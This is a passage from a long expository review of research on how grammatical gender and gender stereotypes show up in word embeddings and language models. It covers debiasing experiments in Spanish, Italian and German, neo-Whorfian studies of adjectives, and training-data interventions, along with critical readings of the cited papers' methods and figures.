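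The masculine generic could produce this asymmetry without any stereotype about particular jobs. *Abogado* (lawyer) has a generic use, while *abogada* nearly always refers to a woman. The masculine form should therefore appear in contexts that are less specifically male and have a weaker gender lean. The score would then reflect how Spanish uses masculine forms rather than what Spanish writers think of women lawyers.

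Comparing languages gives better evidence of stereotypes. Zhou and colleagues scored how strongly each job leaned male or female in English and in Spanish. Jobs that leaned female in one language tended to lean female in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.45. "Nurse" and "mathematician" each leaned the same way in both languages, but "chef" did not. Grammatical agreement cannot explain the English scores, so the shared pattern probably comes from what people write about these jobs.

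The researchers also placed English and Spanish vectors in one space. "Lawyer" was closer to *abogado* than to *abogada*, as expected if the masculine form is the default, but "nurse" was closer to *enfermera*. When they first removed the gender component from the English vectors, the masculine forms were generally closer to the English words. The "nurse" exception may therefore come from a stereotype in the English vectors.

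To correct the imbalance, Zhou and colleagues shifted the two forms of each job along the semantic direction until they were equally far from zero. The Spanish difference fell from 3.69 to 0.31. This is unsurprising because the correction and the measure both concern the balance between the two forms. A more informative test used analogies such as "good is to doctor as *buena* is to what?", where the feminine adjective calls for *doctora*. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. It was originally 0.69 for masculine answers and 0.21 for feminine ones. The most effective correction, which also neutralised the English vectors, changed the scores to 0.64 and 0.35, leaving about three-fifths of the gap.

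Separating grammatical gender signals from word vectors has some support from human data, because WEAT results then agree better with country-level measurements of people's implicit bias.

### Removing agreement before training

To study grammatical gender alone, Gonen and colleagues took 529 pairs of inanimate nouns from SimLex-999, a standard list for testing word vectors, with translations into Italian and German. They divided the pairs into same-gender and different-gender groups and calculated the average cosine similarity of each group. As a control, they did the same for the English versions.

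| Pairs | Average similarity, same gender | Average similarity, different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English versions, grouped by Italian gender | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English versions, grouped by German gender | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

The English gaps show that same-gender pairs happen to be somewhat closer in meaning. Subtracting the corresponding English gap from each language's gap leaves the effect of grammar, which is 0.048 in Italian and 0.033 in German.

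Next, they applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to the Italian nouns. This set every noun's projection on the gender direction to zero, which removed the bias by that measure, but it only reduced the gap from 0.057 to 0.049, closing 17% of the excess.

The effect is small because the gender direction contributes little to the cosine similarity of two nouns. Each independent direction in the space adds one term to the cosine, and the term for the gender direction is the product of the two words' projections onto it. If both projections are about 0.07 in size, as for *secolo* and *zuppa*, the product is roughly 0.005. This term raises the similarity of a same-gender pair and lowers that of a different-gender pair, so removing it narrows the gap between them by about 0.01. The rest of the grammatical signal must lie in other directions, which the method leaves unchanged.

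The more effective approach was to change the text before training. Gonen and colleagues used a version of word2vec that can alter a word's neighbours without changing the word itself. *Viaggio* and *gita* kept their own vectors, but *lungo* no longer appeared beside one and *lunga* beside the other. They tried replacing the neighbours with their lemmas, and also tried putting them all into one gender, which preserves information such as number and tense.

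| Method | Share of excess gap closed, Italian | Share of excess gap closed, German |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the projection after training | 17% | not reported |
| Masculine neighbours, no special corrections | 35% | 12% |
| Lemmas, best version | 69% | 100% |
| Neighbours in one gender, best version | 92% (feminine) | 48% (neuter) |

In the best Italian version, the similarity of different-gender pairs rose from 0.385 to 0.421, while same-gender pairs barely changed. In German, the final gap was 0.043, the same as in English. For these nouns, therefore, nearly all of the excess similarity of same-gender pairs came from the agreeing words around them.

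The failures in the table show that small traces of grammatical gender can preserve much of the signal. Italian *delle* ("of the", feminine plural) corresponds to two masculine forms, the common *dei* and the rarer *degli*. If a program always changes *delle* to *degli*, feminine nouns can still be identified because they occur with *degli* unusually often. The dictionary that supplied the lemmas also listed *delle* and *dei* under different lemmas, so replacing words with their lemmas kept the two forms distinct. With lemmas alone, the Italian method removed only 12.5% of the excess, and correcting such entries by hand raised this to 69%. A gender effect that remains after lemmatisation may therefore come from leftover grammatical gender.

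The treated vectors also did slightly better on standard tasks. Their similarities agreed more closely with human ratings in both languages, and they matched words with English translations more accurately. For example, the nearest neighbours of the masculine *vaso* (jar) now included the feminine *ciotola* (bowl). This suggests that the signal the team removed was mostly noise for representing meaning.

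Swedish allows a different check because its genders, common and neuter, have no connection with men and women. Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, trained a classifier to predict a noun's gender from its vector. It was right 91.4% of the time with vectors trained on ordinary Swedish Wikipedia text. Accuracy fell to 85.6% when grammatical articles were removed from the text before training the vectors, and to 84.7% when the text was stemmed, which cuts off word endings.

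Veeman and Basirat's results support a more modest claim than their conclusion that a large part of the gender information lies in the link between nouns and articles. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 70% of the time, and the original classifier beat that baseline by 21 percentage points. Removing articles cut this lead by 6 points, and stemming cut it by 7. One likely source of the rest is the spelling of the nouns, because fastText, the program they used, builds a word's vector partly from letter sequences within it. A classifier can also use traces of gender too faint to change an average similarity much, so the result is compatible with the near-complete removal in Italian and German.

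Neither experiment covers nouns for people, which matter most for bias. People hold gender stereotypes about doctors and nurses (*médico*, *enfermera*), but not about centuries or soups (*secolo*, *zuppa*). The lemmas around a noun for a person may also differ depending on whether it refers to a man or a woman, and neutralising the endings would leave that difference in place.

### Contextual vectors in Spanish and French

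The experiments above mostly concern methods that give each word a single vector. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) applies the idea of a grammatical direction to contextual vectors. It uses four models released between 2018 and 2020: BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R for both. All four learn by filling in hidden words, unlike the models behind chatbots.

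The study used 5,988 inanimate nouns in Spanish and 5,998 in French, half masculine and half feminine in each language. The nouns appeared in two kinds of context. The controlled contexts were ten bland templates in which someone mentions or describes the thing. The natural contexts were sentences from Wikipedia, where a noun's topic and associations could affect its vector.

The study compared three ways of estimating the grammatical direction. The centroid method subtracts the average feminine vector from the average masculine one. The second method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Zhou and colleagues used. The third, a linear support vector machine, finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. Each method was scored after its direction had been removed from all the vectors. Noun reduction is how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things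 disappeared, and occupation preservation is how much of the gap within 100 job pairs, such as *profesor* and *profesora*, remained. The harmonic score combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Method | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

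Xiao and Li conclude that the centroid method is the most reliable and that controlled contexts give the purest grammatical gender direction, but both conclusions have problems.

To begin with, the paper's description of its measure cannot be right as written. It removes the direction d from a vector e and then projects the result back onto d:

e′ = e − (e · d)d
e′ · d = e · d − (e · d)(d · d) = 0

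Since d has length 1, the answer is always zero. The noun reduction would then be 1 and the occupation preservation 0 for every method, which doesn't match the table. Elsewhere, the paper says the nouns' gap lies along a semantic gender direction rather than the grammatical one. That reading explains the scores, though only the published code could confirm it.

Even on that reading, the centroid method has a built-in advantage. It removes the direction given by the difference between the two groups' averages, which makes those averages equal for the nouns used in the estimate. If the gap is the difference between average projections, it then disappears along every direction. It should nearly disappear for new nouns from the same list too, so noun reduction should be close to 1 however the model represents grammatical gender. This also helps explain why giving less weight to nouns with strong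 male or female associations usually lowered the noun reduction, a result Xiao and Li found disappointing. With weighting, the direction no longer matches the difference between the plain averages.

It is also unclear what a good occupation score would be. *Profesor* and *profesora* differ both in grammatical gender and in the gender of the person, so successfully removing grammatical gender should shrink the gap between them somewhat. LDA has the highest preservation score, but it also removes the least grammatical gender.

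The claim about controlled contexts fails in half of the paper's own comparisons. These are the harmonic scores for the centroid method without weighting:

| Language and model | Controlled contexts | Natural contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BETO | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Spanish, mBERT | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| French, CamemBERT | 0.875 | 0.837 |
| French, mBERT | 0.855 | 0.836 |
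| French, XLM-R | 0.855 | 0.860 |

The averages are 0.882 and 0.876, so the kind of context hardly matters overall. Controlled contexts do better on noun reduction in all six cases, but only by 0.007 to 0.016.

The study still tentatively suggests that the two kinds of gender are partly separable in contextual vectors. If its scores were measured along a semantic direction, removing one grammatical direction eliminated most of the masculine-feminine gap between nouns for things but left about four-fifths of the gap between paired job nouns. The difference between *profesor* and *profesora* would then involve more than membership in two arbitrary noun classes.

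Newer models that generate text also represent grammatical gender internally. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes features in two of them, Llama 3 and Aya-23, linked to concepts such as masculine gender and past tense. For most of these concepts, nearly all the languages tested share several features. A model may therefore use some of the same features to process the masculine in Spanish and in French.

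### From vectors to behaviour

Stereotypes in word vectors matter mainly if they affect what a program does. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether they do in hundreds of trained models. They made word vectors more or less biased, measured the bias with WEAT, and used the vectors in two applications. One was coreference resolution, in which a program decides whom a pronoun refers to. The program is biased if it links "he" to a farmer more reliably than it links "she" to one. The other was hate speech detection, where they compared error rates for messages aimed at different groups.

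Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between WEAT and bias in the applications. The correlation was moderately high in a few conditions, but absent or negative in most. For Spanish, they could test only hate speech detection, because gender marking makes the coreference test trivial. The program can use an ending such as the *-a* of *enfermera* (female nurse) to identify which noun *ella* (she) can refer to. Explicit marking can therefore prevent a stereotype in the vectors from causing errors.

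Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists drawn from the application tests. WEAT scores then correlated moderately to highly with bias in English coreference, but little or not at all with bias in hate speech detection. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero left a difference of about 0.1 in the coreference system's F-score. For newer language models, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between internal and application bias disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the two measurements used different datasets.

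*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an experiment that added a gender vector to Llama-2-7B's internal state just before the model chose the next word. In 92.6% of cases, words of the new gender became more probable than words of the original one. Yet a classifier trained on the altered states could still identify the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the change. Someone who looked only at the classifier's accuracy would wrongly conclude that the intervention had failed.

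Vector measurements can therefore show that a model has absorbed gender information, and experiments such as the Italian one can trace that information to agreement. But only tests of the model's output can show how often it will write *el médico* for a doctor of unknown gender, or whether it will treat a man and a woman differently.

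## Whether the words around a noun carry stereotypes

Gonen and colleagues removed most of the grammatical signal from Italian and German word vectors by neutralising the endings of neighbouring words. Their method does not change which words the writer chose, so if Spanish writers tended to call feminine things delicate and masculine things sturdy, a model could still learn a gender stereotype from sentences about keys and bridges.

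### Experiments with speakers

The idea that grammar could affect descriptions in this way comes from linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people speak influences how they think. The hypothesis goes back to the American linguist Benjamin Whorf, who thought that speakers of Hopi, a language of Arizona, perceived time differently because of their grammar. In neo-Whorfianism, a weaker modern version, the influence is subtle. Under this version, speakers of a gendered language would see an object as slightly masculine or feminine, depending on its noun's gender, and describe it in matching terms.

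The best-known test is an experiment that Lera Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips reported in 2003. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (Kann, 2019) describes the procedure. The researchers chose 24 objects whose names have opposite genders in German and Spanish. Native speakers of each language gave the first three adjectives that came to mind for each object. They answered in English, which has no gender endings. English speakers then rated each adjective as masculine (+1) or feminine (−1).

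The ratings correlated with the noun's gender in the speaker's first language. German speakers, whose word for "key" is masculine (*Schlüssel*), called keys hard, heavy and jagged, while Spanish speakers, whose word is feminine (*llave*), called them beautiful, elegant and fragile. The pattern was reversed for "bridge", which is feminine in German (*Brücke*) and masculine in Spanish (*puente*).

The experiment became famous, but it was only summarised in a book chapter and never published separately. Anne Mickan, Maren Schiefke and Anatol Stefanowitsch tried twice to replicate it and reported in 2014 that both attempts had failed.

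Samuel, Cole and Eacott (2019), in *Grammatical gender and linguistic relativity*, reviewed 43 pieces of research with 5,895 participants in total. They concluded that support for the hypothesis that grammatical gender affects how speakers think about objects depends strongly on the task and its context, and that much of this support has other plausible explanations. In the most common task, participants decide whether an object should have a male or a female voice. The question has no right answer, so a Spanish speaker may choose by the noun's gender, which would show only that they know its grammar.

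Asking for adjectives is a better test because the question need not mention men or women. The results that Samuel and colleagues describe for such tasks are weak:

- Landor (2014) collected adjectives from about 600 speakers of gendered languages and found no effect of grammatical gender.
- Semenuks and colleagues (2017), a group that included Boroditsky, found an effect only when they left out each participant's first adjective. Participants may have fallen back on grammar once they had given their most natural description.
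- Konishi (1993) asked for ratings instead of free descriptions. German and Spanish speakers both rated objects with masculine names as more "potent", but the differences were very small.

Grammatical gender does seem to matter when people deliberately personify things. *Across-language masculinity of oceans and femininity of guitars* cites a finding that the figure's gender follows the noun's grammatical gender in 78% of personifications in visual art. Fatemi's later review, *The influence of grammatical gender on the conceptualization of the world*, notes a drop in studies of the wider question and a bias toward German and English.

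In *Dresses and ties*, Zunino, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a noun's gender conflicts with a stereotype about the object. They asked 550 Spanish speakers in Argentina, Chile and Spain to rate 90 nouns for objects on a seven-point scale. In one version of the questionnaire, participants rated how closely each word was linked to women, and in the other, to men. Thirty of the objects had a male stereotype, 30 had a female one and 30 were neutral. Half the nouns were masculine and half feminine, so the list included mismatches such as *corbata* (tie), which is feminine, and *vestido* (dress), which is masculine.

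For neutral objects, feminine nouns scored higher for women and lower for men than masculine nouns did. For the other objects, the stereotype mattered far more than the noun's gender, which had only scattered effects, some in the unexpected direction. The results also differed between the three countries.

The effect on neutral objects is hard to interpret because the questionnaire asked directly about men or women, which encourages people to answer by the noun's gender. The masculine and feminine nouns also named different objects, such as *lápiz* (pencil) and *toalla* (towel), so part of the difference may come from the objects themselves. The result for stereotyped objects is more useful here. If Spanish texts follow the same pattern, a model should learn to associate ties with men even though *corbata* is feminine.

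### Adjectives in ordinary text

Language models learn from ordinary writing, so preferences found in a laboratory matter only if they also affect that writing. Researchers can check this by comparing the words near masculine and feminine nouns, but they first have to lemmatise the text (reduce each word to its dictionary form), because agreement endings would reveal the noun's gender. *La llave bonita* (the pretty key) then becomes the ungrammatical *el llave bonito*, and the only remaining clue to the noun's gender is that the writer called the key pretty.

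Kann used lemmatised text to build a computer version of the Boroditsky experiment. She trained word2vec vectors on Wikipedia in nine languages: Bulgarian, French, Hebrew, Italian, Polish, Romanian, Russian, Slovak and Spanish. She then used a classifier to tell masculine from feminine nouns by their vectors, and tested it on common nouns for things. With ordinary text, the classifier beat always guessing the more common gender by up to 30 percentage points. When the neighbouring words were lemmatised, it rarely beat that baseline, and never significantly.

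In a second experiment, Kann rotated the vectors so that a single dimension best separated masculine from feminine nouns, then tested that dimension on other nouns. In Spanish, its correlation with grammatical gender was 0.85 for ordinary text and 0.07 for lemmatised text. In the lemmatised text, three of the five most "feminine" nouns were masculine, including *labio* (lip), and four of the five most "masculine" nouns were feminine, including *silla* (chair).

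This is evidence against a strong effect, but such a test could miss a weak one. Kann reports no significant correlation when the neighbours were lemmatised, but some of the correlations were not small. In Russian, the correlation was 0.42 when she lemmatised the neighbours but not the nouns.

Williams, Cotterell and colleagues used a more sensitive method in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020). They extracted noun-adjective pairs from Wikipedia in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For each pair, they kept only the noun's gender and the adjective's lemma. They discarded rare lemmas because lemmatisers make more mistakes on rare words, and a mistake can leave a gender ending on the adjective.

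They then calculated the mutual information between gender and adjective. This is the average, over all combinations, of the pointwise mutual information used earlier for doctors and nurses:

MI(G; A) = Σ p(g, a) × log₂ [ p(g, a) / (p(g) × p(a)) ]

Mutual information is measured here in bits. If half of all nouns are masculine and half feminine, a noun's gender carries one bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information ranges from 0, when the adjective gives no information about the gender, to 1, when it determines the gender completely. To check for chance, the team shuffled the nouns' genders 10,000 times and recalculated the mutual information each time.

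| Mutual information with noun gender | German | Italian | Polish | Portuguese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives describing things | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Verbs with a thing as direct object | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Verbs with a thing as subject | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Adjectives describing people and animals | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.111 |

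All of these relationships are statistically significant, but those for nouns that name things are small. In Spanish, where the relationship with adjectives is strongest, knowing the adjective removes only about 7% of the uncertainty about whether the noun is masculine or feminine. Kann's classifier may well miss a relationship this weak, so the two results are compatible.

Williams and colleagues point out that they did not examine which adjectives go with which gender, so the relationship need not involve stereotypes. Mutual information is also symmetric. It gives the same value whether gender influences the choice of adjective or something else influences both.

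### Meaning as a common cause

The most obvious candidate for that "something else" is the noun's meaning. In Spanish, the word for a fruit is often feminine and the word for its tree masculine, as with *manzana* (apple) and *manzano* (apple tree). Writers call apples sweet and apple trees tall. In a text about orchards, "sweet" would therefore go with feminine nouns and "tall" with masculine ones, but only because of what the nouns mean. German writers also call apples sweet, although the German word for apple, *Apfel*, is masculine. This is an example of confounding, in which a common cause makes two things vary together although neither affects the other.

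*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* describes an attempt to separate the two explanations. The team represented the possible influences as a graph with three arrows:

- from meaning to gender, because the classes are not entirely arbitrary;
- from meaning to adjective, because writers describe what a thing is like;
- from gender to adjective, which is the neo-Whorfian claim.

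The question is whether the third arrow is needed. The team asked which adjectives writers would use if a noun kept its meaning but had a different gender. They estimated the answer with a standard formula from the theory of causal inference:

p(a | do(G = g)) = Σₙ p(a | g, n) × p(n)

Here a is an adjective, g is a gender and n is a noun's meaning. The "do" means the researcher sets the gender instead of observing it. The formula uses p(n), the same mix of meanings for both genders, whereas an ordinary comparison of feminine and masculine nouns would use p(n | g), the mix that occurs with each gender.

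Suppose a text mentions apples and apple trees equally often, the two nouns differ in gender, and apples are always called sweet and trees tall. Knowing the adjective is then enough to know the gender, so the ordinary mutual information is 1 bit. If every noun were made feminine, and gender had no influence of its own, half the adjectives would still be "sweet" and half "tall". The same would be true if every noun were made masculine. The two distributions are identical, so the causal mutual information is 0.

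Real texts never contain a masculine *manzana*, so a program has to estimate how writers would describe one. It can do so from masculine nouns with similar meanings, such as *melón* (melon), if it has some measure of meaning that does not already contain the adjectives. The team used two such measures:

1. *Word2vec vectors.* They trained these on Wikipedia after lemmatising the text and deleting every adjective.
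2. *WordNet vectors.* WordNet is a dictionary-like database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". Vectors built from these links do not depend on how often words occur together in text.

The study covered German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, the team extracted 1.5 to 7.5 million noun-adjective pairs from Wikipedia, using a list of 800 to 950 common nouns for things (fewer for WordNet). A small neural network learned to predict the adjective from the noun's meaning and gender. The table gives mutual information in bits, before and after controlling for meaning.

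| Language | Word2vec, before | Word2vec, after | WordNet, before | WordNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.526 | 0.00012 | 0.412 | 0.00002 |
| Hebrew | 0.331 | 0.00080 | 0.423 | 0.00001 |
| Polish | 0.545 | 0.00017 | 0.533 | 0.000001 |
| Portuguese | 0.413 | 0.00017 | 0.414 | 0.00009 |
| Spanish | 0.238 | 0.00005 | 0.418 | 0.00001 |

The effect of gender falls to less than a thousandth of a bit in every case. The paper's abstract calls the remaining effect insignificant, which is not quite accurate, because in all five languages the results differed significantly from those of models trained on randomly shuffled genders. The case against the neo-Whorfian claim therefore depends on how small the effect is.

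The drop probably overstates how much meaning explains. The figures before controlling for meaning are several times larger than those of Williams and colleagues, who used thousands of nouns in each language. With only a few hundred nouns, the masculine and feminine groups will differ somewhat by chance, and adjectives specific to individual nouns then look like an effect of gender. The causal calculation uses the same nouns for every gender, so it removes these chance differences along with the influence of meaning.

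The network also may not have needed gender much. Each noun has only one gender and its own list of 200 numbers for meaning, so the network could learn most nouns' adjectives from those numbers alone. The Polish result supports this possibility. The Polish WordNet vectors measured meaning poorly, with a correlation of only 0.09 with human judgements of similarity. They should therefore have controlled for meaning badly and left more of the apparent gender effect in place, but the effect fell furthest in Polish.

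Even so, a large effect of grammatical gender on descriptions of things now seems unlikely. The failed replications and Kann's experiments both support this conclusion, although they have different weaknesses. A smaller effect could still exist for some groups of nouns, such as those for tools or body parts, or in writing more casual than Wikipedia's.

### Adjectives from language models

A model could still associate feminine nouns with certain adjectives, whatever the cause of the pattern in its training text. Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, repeated the Boroditsky experiment with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023. They prompted the models in ten languages, asking 50 times for a list of adjectives to describe each noun. They then translated the adjectives into English, which removes the gendered endings, and trained a classifier to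 predict the noun's gender from the adjectives' word vectors.

The table shows how often the classifier was right for Mistral-7B. The middle column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, calculated from the sizes of the noun lists. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy when it had trained only on the other nine languages.

| Language | Classifier | Always guessing the more common gender | Classifier trained on other languages |
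|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 68% | 59% | 63% |
| Czech | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| French | 57% | 64% | 55% |
| German | 60% | 53% | 59% |
| Greek | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Hindi | 54% | 51% | 49% |
| Italian | 68% | 76% | 60% |
| Latvian | 63% | 57% | 52% |
| Portuguese | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Spanish | 63% | 51% | 59% |

Mihaylov and Shtedritski compare the classifier with a coin toss and conclude that it reliably does better. In Czech, French, Italian and Portuguese, however, it was right less often than if it had always guessed the most common gender. Its predictions still carried some information in those languages, because it correctly identified more than half of the nouns of each gender, which is impossible when every guess is the same. In Hindi, the result is within the range expected by chance for a test set of about 83 nouns.

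Some of the information came from nouns for people. The main noun lists included words for relatives and jobs. In Spanish, Mistral-7B used "brave" and "dedicated", which usually describe people, mainly for masculine nouns. When Mihaylov and Shtedritski removed the nouns for people, the results for most languages changed little, but the Spanish figure fell from 63% to 55%.

They did not control for the meaning of the nouns, which could explain their most striking finding, that classifiers trained on other languages succeed. They interpret this as a sign that the models are biased similarly in each language. But the ten noun lists overlap heavily in meaning, and related languages often give a word the same gender. "Night", for example, is feminine in French, Italian and Spanish. A classifier that has learned to link adjectives such as "dark" and "starry" with feminine nouns will classify Italian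 *notte* correctly, even if those adjectives reflect no stereotype about women.

The result would therefore probably not hold under the control used for Wikipedia. A simple check would be to ask the model for adjectives in English and use them to predict the genders of the Spanish nouns. If English descriptions of "night" and "bridge" worked just as well, Spanish grammar would probably play no part in the result. Another check would be to use only nouns with opposite genders in two languages, as Boroditsky and her colleagues did.

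### When the words describe people

A noun's grammatical gender is more strongly related to its adjectives when the noun refers to a person rather than a thing. In the Spanish data of Williams and colleagues, the relationship measured 0.111 bits for people and animals and 0.066 bits for things. Controlling for meaning would not help to explain this difference. *Melón* and *manzana* differ in grammatical gender although both mean fruits, but *profesor* and *profesora* usually refer to people of different genders. Holding the meaning constant would therefore also hold constant the person's gender and any stereotype about it.

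Research in English avoids this problem because most English nouns for people do not indicate gender. It cannot test the effect of grammatical gender, but it can show how much a model's assumptions about gender depend on the content of the surrounding text.

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether a stereotyped word affects a model's guess about a person's gender even when the word has little to do with that person. They built on a known tendency called semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word influences what the model writes. For example, if a prompt says that a man likes yellow, a model may say he drives a school bus. The model might be inferring something about the man, but the effect also appeared when the word described someone else. When the prompt said that Henry likes koalas and asked for Michael's favourite food, the answers still tended to be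 closer in meaning to "koalas" than answers to a prompt without koalas. This happened in all nine models tested, which were eight small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The gender test used 124 concepts with a male or female stereotype, such as a hardware store or a cosmetics store. Each concept appeared in a direct sentence, where someone "shopped at a cosmetics store", and an indirect one, where someone "walked past" it. The model then had to give the person's likely gender. Each sentence had a neutral counterpart for comparison, such as one about someone walking down the street.

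In the indirect version, concepts with a female stereotype raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the shift toward the stereotype was 73% as large as in the direct version.

The researchers also measured the probabilities that four of the open models gave to words such as "she" and "he" immediately after the first sentence. The log-odds moved toward the stereotype by an average of 0.81 in the direct version and 0.66 in the indirect one. If these are natural logarithms, the odds of the stereotyped gender rose by factors of 2.2 and 1.9. The bias therefore appears even when no question asks for a gender.

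The indirect result is more serious because walking past a cosmetics store is hardly evidence of a person's gender. Most of the store's customers may well be women, so guessing that a customer is female could be reasonable. The separate figures for male and female concepts are less reliable than the average because even neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop, moved the models slightly toward female words in the indirect version.

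The same method could help separate grammar from context in Spanish. *Una tienda de cosméticos* (a cosmetics store) and *una ferretería* (a hardware store) are both feminine. If a Spanish model wrote *cansada* more often after the first and *cansado* more often after the second, the nouns' gender could not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues tested only English, so it is unknown whether Spanish models behave this way.

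Context can also include the way a user writes. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One contained features that earlier research had found more often in women's English:

- hedges such as "maybe";
- tag questions such as "isn't it?";
- expressive adjectives such as "lovely";
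- "we" in place of "I".

The other version was more direct. Four models then answered both.

The replies to the first style were generally easier to read, with shorter words and less formal language. The differences were clearest in emails and job applications. Adding an instruction to sign the text with a typical man's or woman's name had almost no effect.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models may be using style as a proxy for gender. Their own result for names makes this less likely, because a woman's name should also have had some effect if the models were adjusting their replies to the user's presumed gender. The models may just be responding to an informal or hesitant request, whoever wrote it. Some rewrites also changed the task slightly. In one example, the user asks the model to compose an email "together", and the reply starts with a friendly offer of help before the email.

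The result could still be unequal, since people who write in this style would get simpler documents whatever the reason. But the effect is probably smaller in everyday use, because the rewritten requests combined several features that are uncommon in real ones. Hedges appeared in only about 5% of the full-sentence requests in the collection the researchers used, and tag questions in fewer than 1%. The English requests also lacked a cue that is common in Spanish, where a user who writes *estoy cansada* instead of *estoy cansado* reveals her gender through a single ending.

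## Experiments that change the training data

If a model trained on text that mostly mentions men also writes mostly about men, the correlation alone does not show that the text is the cause. Collections of text that mention women at different rates usually also differ in topic and age, and the models trained on them may differ in design. A stronger test is to change one property of the text, keep everything else the same and train a model on the changed text. Any reliable difference in the output must then come from that change.

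Counts of training text also don't reliably predict individual word choices. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compares the output of speech translation systems with their training data. In 400 of 453 Spanish examples, the masculine form of the term was more common in the data, yet the system chose the feminine in 116 of them (29%). In the other 53, the feminine was more common, but the system chose the masculine in 31 (58%). Something besides the frequency of each form, perhaps the speaker's voice, must have influenced the choice.

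### Swapping pronouns in English text

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed the text partway through a model's training. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published the training text and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They loaded a checkpoint, altered the documents that came next and resumed training on them in the original order. For comparison, they also resumed training from the same checkpoint on the unaltered documents.

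Researchers measured bias with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where the model must decide whom "she" refers to. They selected jobs for which the model was right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one. Then they found the training documents that mentioned those jobs and changed every stereotypical pronoun to the opposite gender. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models, which had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs.

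Some of the selected sentences probably looked biased only by chance, which would make the gap shrink in any second measurement. The comparison run controls for this because it used the same sentences. The team also repeated each run three times, since training twice on identical text gave slightly different models. The experiment shows that pronouns near job words are one cause of the bias, though the team doesn't claim they are the only one.

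Adding text instead of replacing it has another problem: it also makes the training data more repetitive. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small English models from scratch. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. Both changes reduced the models' language skills by a similar amount, but the reversed copies clearly reduced bias, while the random ones reduced it only slightly. Most of the reduction in bias therefore came from balancing the genders rather than from repetition.

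### Stories about men and stories about women

Derner and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Spanish, Valencian and English using continual pretraining, which trains an existing model further on new text with the same next-word objective. They asked GPT-4o to write very long stories, some only about men and others only about women. From these they made three sets of 5,000 sentences in each language: one about men, one about women and one that alternated sentences from both. The ratio of masculine to feminine references was roughly 100 to 1 in the first set, 1 to 100 in the second and 1 to 1 in the third.

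They then trained three small open models on each set for fewer than 20 steps. Each model continued ten story openings, such as "A story in a hair salon tells that" and "A story at a senior management meeting tells that". The table gives the average number of masculine references per feminine reference in the continuations.

| Language and model | Before | Trained on men | Trained on both | Trained on women |
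|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.38 | 3.89 | 2.08 | 1.14 |
| Spanish, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.81 | 3.77 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.03 | 4.65 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.21 | 6.63 | 2.82 | 0.98 |
| Valencian, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.47 | 4.52 | 2.06 | 1.09 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.77 | 5.90 | 2.04 | 1.10 |
| English, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.98 | 2.31 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
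| English, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.49 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| English, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.01 |

All the original models favoured men, and every kind of training moved the ratio of masculine to feminine references in the expected direction. The largest increase, from 3.21 to 6.63 in Valencian, means that the feminine share of references fell only from 24% to 13%. Training the same model on stories about women changed that share much more, raising it to about 50%. One reason is that the original model already wrote mostly about men, so it had less to learn from stories about them.

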